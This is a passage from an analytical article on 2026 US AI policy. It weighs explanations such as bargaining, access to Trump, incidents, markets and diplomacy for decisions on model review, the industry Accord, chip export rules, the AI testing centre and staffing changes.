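Huang's return was a setback for officials who want to deny China the chips, because he has argued for selling to China with few limits and once called being a China hawk "unpatriotic". Trump had taken him to Beijing in May and seated him at the head table of the September state dinner for Xi. According to Raw Story's summary of its analysis, The Washington Post linked Trump's support to his interest in the stock market, where Nvidia is one of the most valuable companies.

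But the administration kept the restrictions that Huang's allies had opposed for months and promised tougher enforcement against resellers. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security told the Post that "the political reality has changed in Washington around export controls", regardless of who runs Nvidia. He also thought that officials were still too reluctant to close loopholes, and that this was helping China catch up.

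## What decides which side wins?

Trump's dislike of regulation probably mattered most in the administration's 2026 decisions on model review, though none of the usual explanations accounts for every decision it made about AI that year. Both the June order and the Accord left companies legally free to refuse. A well-timed call to Trump could delay an order by twelve days and perhaps shorten a review by sixty days, but there is no good evidence that it changed his basic view. Legal authority was more useful for delaying a decision than for choosing its outcome. Alarming events put AI on the agenda, but officials responded to them in very different ways.

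### Decisions as bargains

The best-known account of how disputes like these end is *Essence of Decision* (1971), a study of the Cuban missile crisis by the political scientist Graham Allison. One of its models treats a government's decision as the result of bargaining between officials who have different jobs, notice different parts of a problem and hold unequal power. The outcome can be something that none of them wanted at the start. Allison offered this model as one alternative to treating a government as a single person who picks the best means to an end, an approach he warned against.

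In this model, an official's bargaining power comes from formal authority, skill, information and standing with the president. It also depends on what Allison called "action channels", the regular routes by which a proposal becomes government action. For example, an export rule goes through the Commerce Department, so Secretary Howard Lutnick has a stronger position than he would if the same policy were issued as an executive order.

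The June order looks like this kind of bargain. The draft allowed up to 90 days for a review, companies had asked for 14, and the order Trump signed allowed 30.

Stephen Krasner, another political scientist, objected in *Are Bureaucracies Important?* (1972) that the president chooses the officials who do the bargaining, decides which of them to listen to and can dismiss them. On this view, these officials' rivalries matter mainly when the president is not paying attention. Krasner also thought Allison's model made it too easy to excuse presidents, because it treats policy as something no one chose and therefore no one is responsible for.

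Krasner's account fits model review better than Allison's does. Officials argued about how long a review should last and who should run it, but the compulsory versions were dropped before Trump had to decide on them, and he has shown no sign of wanting one. On chips, Allison's account is stronger. Trump reportedly approved action against suspected diversion three times before Commerce announced new controls, so he was not simply getting his way. Krasner could reply that Trump may not have minded the delay much, since he kept Lutnick in his job throughout.

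### Five explanations and five decisions

Each of the common explanations makes a prediction that could turn out to be wrong:

- If legal authority over a document decides the matter, the department that issues it should win.
- If late access to Trump decides it, the last person to reach him should win.
- If alarming events decide it, rules should tighten after an incident.
- If market and electoral pressure decides it, policy should follow share prices, large companies or voters, above all near an election.
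- If diplomacy with Xi Jinping decides it, the administration should avoid offending Beijing around the time of a summit.

| Decision | Legal authority | Late access | Alarming events | Markets and elections | Diplomacy with Xi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May postponement | Contradicts: Sacks had none | Supports: he reportedly called that morning | Contradicts: Mythos was a reason to sign | Mixed: some companies objected, but Republican voters favoured testing | Weak: a trip to Beijing delayed the drafting only |
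| June order | Says little: only Trump could sign | Mixed: both sides reached him | Mixed: Mythos explains the subject but not the date | Supports: large developers asked for a framework | Weak: talks with China were waiting for a US policy |
| Stalled self-regulatory proposal | Supports: only Congress could make membership compulsory | No evidence | Contradicts: work stopped weeks after the Hugging Face incident | Contradicts: leading companies backed it | No evidence |
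| Accord | Contradicts: executives wrote it | Mixed: Zuckerberg's first contact was Speaker Johnson | Supports: it followed the summer's incidents | Supports: an election was five weeks away | Contradicts: Trump had just rejected cooperation |
| November chip rule | Mixed: explains the delay but not the result | Contradicts: Lutnick's access did not stop it | Supports: the Nvidia scandal came first | Contradicts: it hurt Nvidia and came after the election | Contradicts: Trump was about to meet Xi |

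The May postponement and the June order make the most useful comparison because so little changed in the twelve days between them. Mythos was as dangerous as before, only Trump could sign, no election or meeting with Xi intervened, and the two texts were nearly identical. The length of the review did change, and so did who took part in the discussions with Trump. In May, Sacks reportedly called Trump without the order's supporters knowing. In June, Wiles and Bessent were at the deciding meeting, while Sacks joined by phone. This supports the access explanation, although Sacks did best when nobody was there to answer him, and the result was a compromise once both sides took part.

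The self-regulatory proposal and the Accord both relied on the industry to check itself, and both had support from leading companies. Work on the proposal had stopped by late August, and Trump signed the Accord about a month later. In between, Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, Mike Johnson proposed a summit and the election came closer. Electoral pressure therefore explains the timing fairly well, but it does not explain why Trump preferred the Accord to a watchdog, which would have answered voters' worries more directly. The simplest explanation for that choice is that the Accord created no regulator.

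The chip rule is hard to reconcile with most of the list. Commerce had the legal authority and was able to delay, but in its own press release it credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. Fear of Beijing's reaction may also have contributed to the delay, yet the administration acted four days before Trump met Xi. The most likely trigger is the Nvidia scandal, which made further delay embarrassing.

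Alarming events don't by themselves explain which side wins, because the same event has preceded opposite outcomes. Anthropic's disclosure of Mythos came before both the postponement and the order, and the Hugging Face incident came before both the stalled proposal and the Accord.

### Sacks after he left the White House

Formal office does not seem to decide which side wins. David Sacks gave up the post of AI czar in March, but two months later he reportedly stopped an order that the chief of staff wanted signed. Frazier and Rozenshtein concluded from this episode that AI policy would depend on "whomever the president happened to talk to last" until Congress made it more stable.

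But Sacks did lose some influence by leaving. When Axios listed the people running AI policy in June 2026, it named Lutnick, Bessent, Wiles and Ryan Baasch, and described Sacks as stepping back from daily work. Sriram Krishnan, who had designed much of the 2025 agenda with him, was about to leave too. From outside, Sacks could object to other people's drafts but could not easily replace them with his own, and the voluntary review he had warned about went ahead.

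He may still have influence through his new position on the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, although the council has no power to regulate. In November the White House said that Trump had commissioned a report on AI's risks from the council, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. He thinks the alarm about AI is overblown, and he may help write that report.

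### Commerce, OSTP and the testing centre

Lutnick is the best example of how legal authority can decide which side wins. Sources told Axios that he had once seemed out of favour because he went off message in television interviews and did not firmly grasp what his department controlled. Then he used a power that no other official in the dispute had, signing the letter that led Anthropic to switch off two models. Within a week he was leading meetings about wider access to advanced AI alongside the G7 summit and standing beside Trump at a press conference.

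Michael Kratsios has no such power at OSTP, and some of his office's rivalry with Commerce has been over little more than status. One source told Curi that Elon Musk would have attended September's G20 meeting in person if the two offices had coordinated better, but another said his team had consistently chosen video and had confirmed this three weeks earlier. Kratsios also raised data centres in his conversation with Musk, although officials reportedly wanted to avoid a subject that was hurting them before the midterms. Neither episode shows a disagreement about how to regulate AI.

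The contest over CAISSI, the testing centre inside Commerce, has more serious consequences. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which summarises a report in The Information, includes two accounts of the plan's origins. A senior Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to help manage the centre. A White House official said that coordination problems with Commerce had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer. Each account flatters the source's own side, but in both the White House was gaining a larger role.

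The Associated Press reported a similar change in November. Two former government officials said that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The former officials asked for anonymity to protect current staff from reprisals. They probably had less reason than the White House official to present the change as harmless, so the change is fairly credible because the two reports agree. Neither report contains evidence that anyone has altered a test result.

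CAISSI was never very independent. It belongs to a department with its own interests in AI and trade, and in May its staff reportedly had to take down a web page about testing agreements. It is also weak:

- Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.
- A director hired in April lost the job within days, and the next one resigned after a few months.
- The head of its parent institute, NIST, doubles as acting director.
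- It has stopped publishing its reports on AI systems.

Members of Congress were asking about the missing reports in August, so the move announced in October cannot have been the original cause. Critics fear that officials will now soften or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Others think that working closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could be right, because a better-funded centre might get its results to officials sooner but publish less. A good test would be whether it publishes an unfavourable finding about a company that signed the Accord. An informal reporting line makes interference harder to detect, since there may be no written record of who can change what.

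The move could also weaken Commerce, because BIS relies on the testing centre to assess models. If the centre's leaders now answer to the White House, Lutnick will keep the legal power to restrict a model but will depend on his rivals for the technical case for using it.

### Clayton and Kupor

Jay Clayton became director of national intelligence in August, AI czar in October and acting national cyber director in November. The second appointment put an intelligence chief in charge of broad discussions about domestic technology and the economy (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). That is an odd assignment for someone whose main job is to coordinate spy agencies, though Clayton's earlier career makes it less so. From 2017 to 2020 he chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises FINRA, the model for the stalled self-regulatory proposal. He also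 knows the securities law that Scott Kupor wants to rely on. He might therefore be open to either approach, but he has not publicly committed to one.

The title of czar gives Clayton no legal power over companies, but his other jobs give him some influence over the June order's review. He coordinates the National Security Agency, whose director decides which models the review covers, and he advises on that choice as national cyber director. In *Trump's cyber leadership shake-up comes at a critical moment* (Sabin, 2026), a former CISA official said the latest appointment could concentrate more authority in the White House. A senior administration official replied that Clayton intended to hold the post only until the Senate confirmed Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer.

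A legal restriction could explain why Clayton got his third job. Trump first chose Davies to run the cyber office in an acting capacity. *Trump's top intelligence official is also taking charge of cyber policy* (Isenstadt and Curi, 2026) cites a White House official who said Trump then decided to nominate her permanently because she had received such strong support. The Federal Vacancies Reform Act generally bars a nominee from serving as acting head of the same office unless she has already spent at least 90 days as its deputy. Someone else had to fill in, and Clayton was already working closely with the office. The appointment is therefore poor evidence of a power grab, although it gives him more power while it lasts.

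Reports conflict on Kupor's position in the task force. Curi calls him a co-chair, but Ruberry says that Clayton and the FTC chairman, Andrew Ferguson, head it. ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) says Clayton leads it and lists Kupor as a member with Ferguson and Emil Michael. Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026) says JD Vance and Bessent are also members. The administration may have changed the arrangement after the announcement, or Curi may have used the title loosely.

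Whatever his title, Kupor was explaining the group's aims to reporters in October and was going to collect views from the energy, manufacturing, security and financial industries. Someone who gathers evidence for a committee can often influence which options it considers. But Kupor says the whole group works under Trump's instruction that nothing may hold up innovation. If so, its members are bargaining over a narrow range of choices, as Krasner would expect.

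### From Wiles to Miller

On November 6, three days after the midterm elections, Trump announced that his deputy chief of staff, Stephen Miller, would replace Susie Wiles as chief of staff the following Monday. Wiles was moving to the "Trump Political Operation", but he didn't give details of her new role (Whisnant (2026), in *Stephen Miller takes over Trump White House as Susie Wiles shifts roles*). Republicans had just lost control of Congress, so the election is a more likely explanation for the change than AI.

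The change may still affect AI policy considerably. Wiles did much of her work out of public view. Bloomberg Government noted that even her May statement about not "picking winners and losers" came from an X account she had only just opened. Her influence came largely from coordinating the departments, and The Information says she and other departing officials left a "void". When Trump created the task force, he told it to report to him and his chief of staff, so Miller presumably inherited that role. Miller's view on reviewing models is unclear.

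Semafor's *Trump’s White House inner circle is shrinking*, written while Wiles was still chief of staff, warned that losing even one gatekeeper could expose Trump to people with their own ideas for his agenda. That is plausible, but Sacks reportedly reached the president in May without telling Wiles's staff, even though she was still in the job. Wiles was more successful at reviving a blocked proposal. Without someone willing to do that, a single objection might end an order's chances instead of delaying it.

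Cairncross left less than two weeks after Miller took over, and reporters heard different reasons. Two sources told Isenstadt and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, that the departure was amicable. They said he did not want to serve another two years and was leaving in time for the Senate to confirm a successor before Democrats took control in January. Matishak (2026), in *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership*, reports that Miller had pushed for the change, arguing that Cairncross lacked the credentials. Both accounts could be true, since an official who knows he is unwanted may prefer to leave politely, and the Senate's calendar gave Cairncross a good reason to go quickly.

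Nobody has publicly tied Bessent to Cairncross's exit, so it isn't clearly a victory for him, although his allies had complained since June that Cairncross lacked urgency. The exit also came during a run of technology failures, including a nationwide halt to flights and a disruption to the National Security Agency's classified network. Officials said there was no sign of a coordinated cyberattack, but the failures made it more awkward to have a cyber director without a formal background in cybersecurity.

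The gap extends below the top jobs. Thomas Lind, Cairncross's head of policy, left in June and joined OpenAI in October. CISA, which helps design the review of new models, has only an acting director, and Trump's nominee to lead it faces opposition from both parties. After widespread layoffs and buyouts, the agency had about 400 candidates going through hiring or security clearance in November. One former senior cyber official told Sabin that constant turnover had left the country with "no cyber leadership team in place". Liz Huston, the White House spokesperson, replied that cybersecurity was one of Trump's top national security priorities.

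These vacancies suggest a sixth explanation. If the government lacks people who can test a model or draft a rule, companies may get their way without persuading anyone. A CISA official made a similar point to Sabin, saying the administration might "cede the narrative back to the companies". The Accord fits this explanation well, because executives arrived with a text and there are no reports that officials had a competing one.

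### How good is the evidence?

Most accounts of who influenced whom come from people with a stake in the answer. An official whose plan has failed may blame an outsider's phone call, and an adviser may claim credit for a clause that was already in the draft. Why a president changed his mind is far harder to establish than why Musk appeared at the G20 by video, and two informed people disagreed even about that.

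Several reports that seem to confirm one another may also share sources. Curi wrote or co-wrote many of the most detailed accounts of the factions, including those on the G20, the task force, the chip dispute and Clayton's latest job. These accounts could still be accurate, but if they rely on the same few officials, they are much weaker evidence than independent reports would be.

Official denials vary just as much in value. The White House's general assurances of close teamwork rule out very little, because people who work closely together can still disagree. Commerce's denial that Bessent had confronted Lutnick at a particular meeting deserves more weight, because it concerned a specific event and a witness could disprove it. When the Associated Press asked about CAISSI, the White House neither confirmed nor denied anything, and talked about the task force instead of answering the specific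 questions.

The evidence for late access is also weak because Trump must receive many last-minute calls, and reporters mostly hear about the ones that seem to work. Judging how much such calls matter would also require counting the failures. There were at least two likely failures in November. Lutnick travelled with Trump just after Commerce announced the chip rule, and Xi met Trump days later, yet the rule survived. Nobody knows what either man said to Trump about the rule, but if the last person to speak to him wins, it is unclear why neither got it withdrawn.

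The chip rule appeared six days after Miller became chief of staff on November 9, but that timing is weak evidence that he broke the deadlock. Trump had reportedly approved action on November 5, and Commerce staff seem to have been drafting a rule already. It is at least as plausible that Wiles's departure made it easier for Bessent to take the quarrel onto television, but there is no direct evidence for either claim.

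Documents are more reliable than interviews. The leaked May draft showed how little the order changed after Sacks objected, which interviews alone might never have settled. Drafts of the self-regulatory proposal and the chip rule would probably reveal more about who won those arguments than more anonymous quotations would. Democrats will be able to demand such papers when they take over congressional committees in January, though the White House may refuse to hand over records of advice to the president.
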